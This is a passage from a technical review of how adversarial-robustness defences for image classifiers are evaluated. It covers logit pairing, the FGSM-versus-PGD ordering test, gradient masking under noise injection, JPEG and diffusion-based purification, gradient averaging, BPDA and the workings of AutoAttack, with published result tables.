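Here x is a training image, x′ is an adversarial example made from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give both images the same label. The penalty also pushes the network to give them similar scores for every other class.

Logit pairing seemed to be a large improvement. With ε = 16/255, adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and logit pairing raised this to 27.9%, or 30.2% on a different architecture. These results are for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model chooses a particular wrong label. They are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

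Kannan and colleagues used eight attacks, four single-step and four multi-step, and published only the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. This is a sound way to report robustness, since an attacker would choose the best attack, but it doesn't show whether the multi-step attacks beat the single-step ones. The multi-step attacks took at most ten steps, each no larger than 2/255.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that the defence's developers had released. They first ran the developers' attack code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 greatly reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy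 was 0.1%.

They plotted the loss around individual images to find out why the shorter attacks had failed. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the original image and made the surrounding loss surface bumpier. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but it still found adversarial examples.

The developers accepted this result but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore doesn't prove that the original 27.9% was wrong, but it does show that the method can produce a network with almost no robustness and that an attack with few steps can miss this.

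### More steps and thousands of restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit pairing on three datasets, along with two variants that take less compute because they don't need adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing makes the scores for two random unaltered images more alike, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

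Mosbach and colleagues had to train the models that needed less compute themselves because no one had released the originals. They searched for the attack's best step size and number of steps, then repeated it from many random starting points. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the default PGD attack, a longer attack with larger steps, and the longer attack with restarts. On MNIST, the longer attack had 200 steps instead of 40, and the restarts used 10,000 starting points. On the other two datasets, it had 400 steps instead of 10, with 100 starting points.

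| Dataset | Model | Default | Longer | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| | Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| | Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing (released) | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
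| | Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

The default attack ranks the wrong model higher on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing scores 11 points above adversarial training under the default attack but 5 points below it under the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the released logit-pairing network goes from 6.3 points ahead to 12.7 behind. An unconverged attack overestimates every model's robustness, by much more for some models than for others.

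Restarts mattered most on MNIST, where they cut the accuracy of logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%. For some images, nearly every run against the clean logit-pairing model ended at a low loss, and the attack succeeded only when a run happened to start in a good place. This undermines a common reason for trusting PGD. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD approximates the worst case because runs from different starting points reach similarly high losses. They had observed this on their own networks, but it does not hold for a defence that distorts the loss surface.

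Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attack, slightly more than adversarial training, even when the rest of the training loss used only unaltered images. However, for some images, this model's loss peaked at the original image, a shape that can trap an attack. They left open whether the small advantage over adversarial training was real or came from this distortion. A distorted loss surface is a reason to try stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove that a defence has failed.

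Neither critique gives single-step results, so logit pairing can't be counted as a defence that passed the ordering test and was then broken. It supports the narrower point that a short PGD attack can miss nearly all of a model's adversarial examples.

### How little a multi-step attack must do to pass

A defence passes the ordering test if a multi-step attack leaves its accuracy no higher than FGSM does. At ε = 0.02, FGSM left the diverse ensemble with 61.7% accuracy, but the ensemble's true robust accuracy was zero. It would therefore have passed with any PGD result from zero to 61.7%. The published PGD result was 30.4%, about halfway between the FGSM result and the true value.

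The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, and AutoAttack reduced a network from the same paper to about 44%. A PGD attack that passed the test could therefore have overstated robustness by at most about 12 points, compared with more than 60 for the diverse ensemble. The test looks more reliable on adversarially trained networks partly because FGSM already gives a fairly accurate estimate of their robustness. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies, because that would require knowing the true robust accuracy.

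Improving the multi-step attack also widens the margin by which a defence passes the test. On the diverse ensemble, PGD's lead over FGSM was 31.3 points with ten steps. It would be 61.3 points with the 100 steps and five restarts that Croce and Hein used, even though that stronger attack removed the evidence that the defence was robust.

Adding more multi-step attacks does not necessarily make the test stronger. Pang and colleagues had used two besides PGD. One starts from the original image, and the other, the momentum iterative method (MIM), carries over part of each step's direction into the next. All three took ten steps of ε/10, and at ε = 0.02 they left the defence with between 30.4% and 35.9% accuracy. These results were not three independent confirmations, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the attacks are so similar that when one fails, the others probably will too. Similarly,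 Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD and MIM both stalled at about 16% accuracy on their undefended ballot classifier trained on borderline marks.

### Were these failures of the test?

One could argue that the test was not at fault, because the developers ran their attacks badly and a well-run attack would have exposed the defences before publication. This argument has considerable merit. Tramèr and colleagues got from 48% to 7% with ordinary PGD by changing only the step size, the number of steps and the number of runs. Engstrom and colleagues needed only a longer PGD attack. Carlini and colleagues' checklist already advises evaluators to check that extra steps do not make an attack more successful.

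There is also evidence that PGD is usually a good attack when it runs for long enough. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) compares ordinary fixed-step PGD with the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, which takes far more computation. On ImageNet, the two robust accuracies usually differ by no more than 1%. In the paper's tests, APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse. Against models like these, a converged PGD figure can be close to the best available estimate of robust accuracy.

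The reply is a sound defence of PGD, but it doesn't justify the inference from the ordering test. People use the test to find out whether an evaluation is good. If bad evaluations pass it easily, a pass can't reassure a reader that the evaluation was good. The reply also makes the comparison with FGSM unnecessary. Once an evaluator has shown that more steps, other step sizes and more restarts make no difference, those results are evidence that the attack has converged, and the FGSM figure adds almost nothing.

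Experienced researchers made these mistakes too. Goodfellow had introduced FGSM and Kurakin its iterative version, yet their evaluation of logit pairing on ImageNet used at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues did warn that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed. If the inventors of both attacks could stop too early, a rule that relies on evaluators noticing the problem offers little protection.

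Mustafa and colleagues' network is also a partial exception to the reply. PGD with 100 steps of ε/10 and five restarts would satisfy many reviewers, but it left 17.0% accuracy on a network whose true robust accuracy was below 0.3%. The evaluator needed a different step size or a different kind of attack, as well as more patience.

### More recent defences

The clearest cases of deterministic defences that passed the ordering test and were then broken date from 2019 and 2020, but researchers still use the argument. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) presents a defence that works when the model is used rather than when it is trained. It notes that multi-step attacks are stronger than single-step ones, "indicating that gradients are reliable". Unlike the earlier papers, it also tests whether a much longer attack does better. The evaluation increased one AutoAttack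 attack from 100 steps to 200 and from one restart to ten, and gave the other attacks more restarts. The defence's accuracy barely changed, which is much better evidence of convergence than the ordering. A competing defence, SODEF, lost about nine points in the same comparison.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a newer defence that attracted cautious enthusiasm before its critics partly broke it. They needed only existing techniques, as with the diverse ensemble. Part of the enthusiasm came from the model's interpretable gradients, which means that the changes that most affect its answer make sense to a person. Many robust models have such gradients, but so do some models with little robustness, so having them doesn't show that a model is robust. The inference from the ordering test fails for the same reason. The critics also recommend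 saving the adversarial examples and checking them against the original defence with a separate program, so that a bug in the attack can't distort the result.

Sabre is different, because its evaluation seems to have failed the ordering test. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), fixing one line of the defence's code breaks it. The critique included the standard advice to check that iterative attacks beat single-step ones. Sabre's developers replied that this would hold only if iterative attacks stopped changing an image once the model misclassified it, which the usual implementations don't do. They have a point about attacks that return only their last image, but an attacker can fix that by keeping any image that succeeds. The single-step attack's better result was a reason to distrust the evaluation, and the developers had explained it away.

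## Randomised and input-cleaning defences that passed the test

Some defences randomly change the network or the image each time they classify an image. Others clean the image first, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. Both kinds can give an attack misleading gradients while PGD still beats FGSM. The clearest case is parametric noise injection, a randomised defence. According to its critics, it passed all five checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed, yet its noise added no robustness.

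### Why noise leaves the order unchanged

Randomised defences rarely hide the gradient so thoroughly that its signs are purely random, which would favour FGSM. One draw of the noise usually gives a gradient that is partly right. Each PGD step uses a new draw, so over many steps the errors tend to cancel while the correct part adds up.

Suppose the most harmful direction for each pixel value is the same throughout the allowed region, and each noisy gradient gets its sign right 60% of the time. FGSM then moves 60% of the pixel values by ε in the harmful direction and 40% by ε in the opposite direction, so the average movement in the harmful direction is 0.2ε. Ten PGD steps of ε/4, starting from the original image, move the pixel values an average of 0.37ε in that direction. Without noise, both attacks would move every pixel value by the full ε. The noise weakens both attacks, but PGD still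 does almost twice as much damage as FGSM to a linear classifier.

PGD has this advantage only if its steps add up to more than ε. Ten steps of ε/10 would average 0.2ε, the same as FGSM.

Randomness can also give a multi-step attack successes that have nothing to do with gradients. Suppose a defence misclassifies an unaltered image on 2% of draws. An evaluator who checks the model after each of 100 steps, and counts any mistake as a success, will record a success 87% of the time even if the attack never changes the image. A single-step attack gets only one draw, so it succeeds 2% of the time. Counting a success at any step is good practice on a deterministic model, but on a random one it can make the defence pass the ordering test by chance. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this by also reporting results that counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image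 on all ten draws.

### Averaging the gradient

The standard remedy is gradient averaging, also known as expectation over transformation (EoT). Before each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the same image for T separate draws of the noise, z₁ to z_T, and takes the mean:

ḡ(x) = (1/T) · [ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y; z₁) + … + ∇ₓL(θ, x, y; z_T) ]

PGD then follows the sign of ḡ instead of that of a single noisy gradient. The random error in the mean shrinks with the square root of T, so 25 draws reduce it to a fifth. If the noise in the example above follows a normal distribution, 25 draws raise the share of correct signs from 60% to about 90%. The table shows how far each attack moves the average pixel value in the harmful direction.

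| Gradient | Correct signs | FGSM | PGD, ten steps of ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 60% | 0.20ε | 0.37ε |
| Mean of 25 draws | 90% | 0.80ε | 0.96ε |
| No noise | 100% | ε | ε |

PGD leads in both noisy rows, so its lead doesn't tell an evaluator how much of the gradient the noise is hiding.

Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, which its developers had tested with only one gradient step. Averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step made them useful, and accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its developers had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible" and attacked only a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. Their attack had overfitted to those patterns. Drawing new patterns at every step reduced accuracy to 0%.

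Choosing between networks at random can have the same effect as adding noise. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a defence that randomly picks one of three networks with different architectures for each prediction. When PGD attacked the networks separately, their average accuracy was 30%. The random combination had 64% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, but 29% against AutoAttack, which averages gradients when set up for random models.

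### The counterexample

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and let training choose how much. Each value v becomes

ṽ = v + α · η, where η is drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer and α is the noise level the network learns. In the default "layerwise" version, each layer has one α for all its weights. Ordinary training drives α almost to zero because noise makes the training images harder to classify. The method therefore also needs adversarial training.

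On CIFAR-10, a small network with this defence had 54.48% accuracy under FGSM and 45.94% under seven-step PGD, so the multi-step attack was stronger, as expected. Rakin and colleagues reported that its accuracy under PGD was 6.8 points higher than with adversarial training alone. They were also aware that randomised defences can obfuscate gradients, and criticised others for doing so.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the five warning signs as a checklist for ruling out obfuscated gradients, and presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked the networks using FGSM and ten-step PGD, each with a random starting point and five restarts. They then repeated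 the attacks on the noisy networks, averaging the gradients over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| ε | Noise | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 82.90 | 72.24 | – | 65.44 | – |
| | Weights, layerwise | 83.16 | 77.60 | 71.30 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| | Weights, by channel | 84.50 | 77.62 | 70.20 | 68.92 | 60.02 |
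| | Weights, by element | 83.18 | 76.00 | 69.96 | 68.74 | 61.70 |
| | Outputs, layerwise | 85.06 | 75.52 | 69.16 | 66.74 | 59.04 |
| | Outputs, by channel | 85.20 | 75.38 | 69.12 | 66.64 | 59.08 |
| 4/255 | None | 78.12 | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| | Weights, layerwise | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| | Weights, by channel | 82.54 | 72.68 | 60.36 | 60.38 | 42.62 |
| | Weights, by element | 79.76 | 72.42 | 62.86 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
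| | Outputs, layerwise | 82.08 | 67.32 | 56.90 | 55.12 | 42.64 |
| | Outputs, by channel | 81.92 | 67.90 | 57.84 | 55.92 | 43.34 |

Every noisy network looks more robust than the network without noise under ordinary PGD, but is less robust when the attack averages gradients. The layerwise network's lead of 4.8 points at ε = 2/255 becomes a deficit of 2.7, and its lead of 9.7 points at ε = 4/255 becomes a deficit of 6.4.

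An evaluator could not have detected this from the order of the attacks or the size of the gap between them, because PGD led FGSM by similar margins on both networks. At ε = 2/255, the lead was 7.3 points on the layerwise network and 6.8 on the network without noise. At ε = 4/255, it was 10.6 and 10.8.

Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in DeiT-S, a transformer they fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They put noise in only one layer of each block and averaged over five draws.

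| ε | Noise | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 53.27 | – | 42.33 | – |
| | Layerwise | 58.06 | 54.40 | 44.84 | 40.60 |
| | By channel | 57.02 | 53.58 | 44.47 | 40.96 |
| | By element | 56.66 | 53.49 | 44.49 | 41.08 |
| 4/255 | None | 39.98 | – | 27.24 | – |
| | Layerwise | 47.12 | 41.56 | 31.07 | 25.90 |
| | By channel | 45.07 | 40.78 | 30.22 | 26.11 |
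| | By element | 44.24 | 40.61 | 29.99 | 26.13 |

The differences are smaller here, with the noisy transformers scoring 1.1 to 1.7 points below the transformer without noise. Averaged FGSM would have missed these differences, because all six noisy transformers still look better than the originals under that attack. The evaluator needed both many steps and averaged gradients to detect the drop.

### What the counterexample proves

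All 16 noisy networks, across both architectures, passed the ordering test, but each was less robust than the same network without noise. A defence can therefore pass easily even when its entire apparent benefit comes from masking. Because the 16 networks are variants of a single defence, the results don't establish how often masked defences pass in general.

However, the layerwise ResNet-50 still classified 62.70% of images correctly under the averaged attack at ε = 2/255. Adversarial training probably accounts for this, since a CIFAR-10 network that Rakin and colleagues trained with the noise but without adversarial examples had 0% accuracy under PGD. Anyone who concluded from the ordering test that the ImageNet network had some robustness would have been right, but crediting the noise for it was a mistake.

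It is less clear that the noise did harm. Most of the noisy networks were more accurate on unattacked images, by 3.9 points for the layerwise ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. Adversarial training often makes a network more robust but less accurate on such images, so the noise may have shifted the balance towards accuracy. It may also have weakened the adversarial examples used in training, which were also generated using the noisy network.

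Popovic and colleagues rely on the original CIFAR-10 evaluation for the claim that the defence passes all five checks. Their results on ImageNet networks directly confirm that it passes the ordering test, but they do not report the other four checks there. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list and caution that even this may not catch every case.

### Rough loss surfaces

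Their caution was justified, because averaging barely affected the same defence on CIFAR-10. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that some defences make the loss surface rough as well as random. Averaging over the noise gives a better estimate of the gradient at one point, but on a rough surface even the exact gradient may be a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby.

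Their attack therefore averages over nearby points as well. It adds small random changes η₁ to η_m to the current image and uses

ḡ(x) = (1/m) · [ ∇ₓL(θ, x + η₁, y) + … + ∇ₓL(θ, x + η_m, y) ]

Averaging the gradients at randomly changed copies of the image approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. If the random changes are too small, they don't smooth the loss, and if they are too large, the sampled points are too different from the image to be informative. Against a random defence, the attacker also averages over several draws of the defence's noise at each point. With 16 points and 16 draws at each, every attack step requires 256 gradients.

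The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. All four defences add noise inside the network.

| Defence | Plain PGD | Smoothed | Averaged over noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 50.6 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 34.8 |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 47.2 |
| SE-SNN | 46.6 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 21.3 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 53.3 |

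Averaging the gradients of parametric noise injection lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, which might have led an evaluator to conclude that the defence did not mask its gradients. Smoothing alone would have given the same impression. Using both together lowered accuracy by almost 16 points, and extending the combined attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy to 13.7%.

Eustratiadis and colleagues had proposed the last defence in the table a year earlier. Their paper is one of those that Popovic and colleagues cite for relying on the checklist. Smoothing the loss also strengthens attacks on deterministic defences with rough loss surfaces. One of these defences, k-Winner-Takes-All, replaces a standard part of the network with a discontinuous function. Its accuracy was 48.2% under 100 steps of PGD and 30.7% when the attack smoothed the loss.

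### Steps that have no derivative

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the output exactly the same. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who computes the exact gradient can't use it to work out how to change the image.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the way forward, to see what the classifier actually receives. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the awkward step with a smooth substitute. If f is the classifier and g is a cleaning step that changes the image only slightly, the simplest substitute is to treat g as doing nothing:

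∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The real defence must stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was much less effective or failed completely.

With this method, they reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression to 0%. They also attacked thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into strings of ones and zeros, by replacing its sudden jumps with gradual slopes. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

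A cleaning defence can pass the ordering test by a wide margin once the attacker has a usable gradient. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) used a smooth approximation of JPEG to attack a ResNet-50 behind one round of JPEG compression. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 89.5% under FGSM and 21.8% under ten-step PGD. PGD's 68-point lead shows that the gradient was useful, but the defence was weak, since accuracy fell to 21.8%. When the attacks ignored the compression, the order reversed slightly, with accuracy at 97.9% under FGSM and 98.6% under PGD. Those were in effect transfer attacks, so the reversal is little evidence about the gradients of the full system.

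### A front end with ordinary gradients

Gradient masking can occur without randomness or rounding. Boytsov and colleagues placed a small denoising network in front of an undefended classifier. Every operation in this front end is differentiable, and it has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients pass through. They kept the classifier fixed and adversarially trained only the front end, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

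The table shows accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. PGD used 50 steps and five restarts. Square is the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients.

| Dataset | Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with substituted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
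| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 21 | 0 |

The attack in the last column relies on the front end barely changing the image. It ignores the front end in the backward pass and uses the gradient of the classifier alone. In ten steps, it did what fifty steps with the true gradient could not.

Boytsov and colleagues report no single-step results, so these models can't count as having passed the ordering test. FGSM would have had to push the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 below 88% for the test to expose the masking. Three other signs did expose it:

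- Gradient-free attacks did far better than gradient attacks.
- Accuracy fell slowly as ε grew and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change the image without limit.
- Bypassing the front end reduced accuracy almost to zero.

They also checked for the rounding problem that had stopped PGD on the ballot classifiers. The gradients contained no invalid numbers, and only 10–30% of their entries were smaller than 0.01, so their size was normal, but they were still useless for guiding the attack.

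Adding randomness hid one of the warning signs. Boytsov and colleagues put front ends on lightly adversarially trained classifiers and chose among three such models at random. On CIFAR-10, this defence kept 92.4% accuracy under gradient attacks and 90.8% under Square, a gap that few evaluators would find alarming. But adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends lowered accuracy to 18.2%.

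### Fifty rounds of JPEG

Räber and colleagues tested whether several rounds of compression remove more of an attack than one round does, using an iterative attack that followed the gradient through every round. On Imagenette at ε = 8/255, accuracy rose from 21.1% with one round of JPEG to 92.7% with five and 99.0% with fifty. They concluded that repeated compression greatly strengthens the defence.

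Much of the same team then overturned the finding in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025). They attacked the repeated defence on ImageNet with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, using fewer rounds to compute the gradient than the defence used to clean the image.

| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
| 50 | 25 | 65.74% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
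| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.94% |

Accuracy under attack depended on how many rounds of JPEG the attacker computed the gradient through, and hardly at all on how many the defender used. Fifty rounds were almost as easy to defeat as one when the attacker computed the gradient through a single round. The last row confirms this with an attack on the undefended classifier, whose accuracy without any attack is 80.64%. A gradient computed through 25 rounds barely lowered that accuracy.

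Neither paper reports a single-step attack on repeated JPEG, so it is unknown whether that defence would have passed the ordering test. The attack through all fifty rounds failed because it followed the defence exactly, although that exact match makes it look like the most thorough white-box evaluation possible.

### Masking and real gains in compression

Räber and colleagues also tested compression programs that use neural networks. One of them, Hyperprior, is an extreme case of masking. At ε = 4/255, PGD with 400 steps reduced accuracy only from 79.20% to 78.92%. When they replaced the gradient with random noise, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. They then trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient instead, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

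Hyperprior also shows the limits of checking whether more steps make an attack stronger. An attack with a useless gradient levels off immediately, so a plateau is evidence of robustness only if the attack is already known to be able to make progress.

CRDR is a compression program with a setting for how realistic its output looks. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. The table shows accuracy in per cent at ε = 4/255.

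| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

Räber and colleagues argue that the advantage of high realism does not come from masking. Accuracy falls almost to zero at larger ε, attacks that use the true gradient work better than attacks that use most substitutes, and the loss surface is no rougher at high realism than at low. The high-realism version starts with higher ordinary accuracy, but this does not explain the whole advantage, because after 400 steps it keeps 31% of its original accuracy and the low-realism version keeps 17%.

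Even so, this does not show that realism makes images hard to attack. Both versions have a much rougher loss surface than the classifier alone, and Räber and colleagues accept that some masking remains. For repeated CRDR compression, as for JPEG, attacks worked better when they used fewer rounds of compression than the defence did. Räber and colleagues also put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench, and it lowered accuracy under attack for all eleven. They suggest that compression may discard details that these classifiers need, or that the classifiers have adapted too closely to uncompressed images.

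### Wrong gradients in diffusion-based cleaning

A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. Diffusion-based cleaning adds some noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The output is random, and computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory because the gradient passes through dozens of denoising steps.

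Early evaluations therefore used approximations. The developers of DiffPure, a well-known defence of this kind, estimated the gradient with the adjoint method and averaged it over the noise. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this attack flawed, and adds that one proposed replacement still did not compute the full gradient. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) point out that most developers of cleaning defences had treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, and question whether it is.

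BPDA works well on JPEG because JPEG barely changes a clean image, so treating it as doing nothing is nearly correct. Diffusion models change even clean images considerably, which is why BPDA is much less effective against diffusion-based cleaning, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that such a defence is robust. The ordering test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because FGSM and PGD would use the same wrong gradient.

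Attackers have since found ways to compute better gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) works through the denoising steps in segments to save memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others as needed, which gives the exact gradient but takes longer. It then averages over the noise. It uses PGD rather than AutoAttack, partly because AutoAttack's version for random models has sometimes been weaker than the standard version.

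A small experiment by Räber and colleagues shows how much the choice of gradient matters. They first trained a network to imitate a diffusion-based defence and used that network's gradient to attack the defence, as they had done with Hyperprior. At ε = 8/255, accuracy on 100 images was 69% under attack and 68% without it. They then attacked a weaker version of the defence, with only nine denoising steps, using the full gradient and averaging over the noise. On 64 images that the defence had initially classified correctly, accuracy averaged 28.1% between steps 50 and 100 of the attack, and only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly throughout. The 14.1% figure partly reflects chance, since the defence also makes random mistakes on unattacked images.

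The full-gradient attack took two days on two high-end processors. At that rate, one processor would need more than eight years to attack all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that slowing an attacker down does not make a defence more robust, but for diffusion-based cleaning, the slowness makes robustness much harder to measure.

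## Whether further tests make the evidence sufficient

Few researchers offer the ordering test as their only evidence. The checklists that include it also recommend running longer attacks, raising ε, sampling random points, attacking without gradients and trying adversarial examples made on other models. Each of these checks can expose faults that the ordering test misses. Passing them makes a robustness figure more credible, but the figure is still an upper bound on the defence's true robustness.

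### What each added check can expose

Doubling the number of steps shows whether an attack stopped too early, which was the main fault in the published evaluation of the diverse ensemble. If accuracy stays the same, the attack has converged, but possibly to a poor result. When Croce and Hein attacked adversarially trained networks, their self-adjusting attack, APGD, reached a higher loss than 1,000 steps of PGD at any of seven fixed step sizes. Extra steps also can't make up for an unsuitable loss function. On seven of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ε = 8/255, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy more than ten points higher than the full AutoAttack did.

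Raising ε reveals gradients that don't help an attack at any distance, but it doesn't show that the attack works at the original ε. The accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' network fell to zero as ε grew, as it should, but at the original ε their attack still failed to find adversarial examples that existed for about a third of the images.

Random search works only where adversarial examples are common. If they fill one millionth of the allowed region, 100,000 random points have about a 10% chance of including one. Zhou and colleagues drew that many points and found none. For a single image, that result shows with 95% confidence only that adversarial examples fill less than about 0.003% of the region, and a gradient attack can find much rarer ones.

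Gradient-free attacks use the model's outputs to guide the search, so they are far stronger than blind sampling. But they can produce nearly the same result as a faulty gradient attack. Wang and Zhang had reported a robust accuracy of 66.9% for one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The full AutoAttack reduced this to 26.9%, but Square Attack, its gradient-free part, only reduced it to 66.8%, which on its own would have looked like independent confirmation of the reported figure.

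Adversarial examples made on another model get round masked gradients if the two models share weaknesses. If the models don't share weaknesses, the examples fail, so a defence can pass this check without being robust. Mustafa and colleagues' network passed this check too, with 88.8% accuracy.

A defence that passes all these checks has better support than one that passes only the ordering test. How much better depends on whether the checks' errors are independent. If each check let through 80% of broken defences and the errors were independent, only 33% would pass all five. In practice, a single cause can make several checks miss the same broken defence, which is how noise injection could pass all five checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed.

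### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack combines several of these checks in one program with fixed settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

The first two are versions of APGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

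- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss and continues from there. It therefore explores widely at first and then searches more closely around the best point. If it halves the step size at each of the first three reviews, the step size is ε/4 by iteration 58.

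The two versions of APGD maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which fails when a model's scores are so large that the probabilities round to 0 and 1. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score for the correct class, z_w is the highest score for any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong.

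Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 6 and 2. The DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If the developer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model makes the same decisions and the DLR loss is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR to target nine wrong classes in turn.

The new loss lowered accuracy more than the new step-size rule did. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with cross-entropy loss, using the fixed-step version that most often did best with that loss. Switching to APGD with the same loss lowered the average to 54.00%, and then switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

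The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, rather than the change that gives the highest loss within ε. It repeatedly treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. It may query the model up to 5,000 times.

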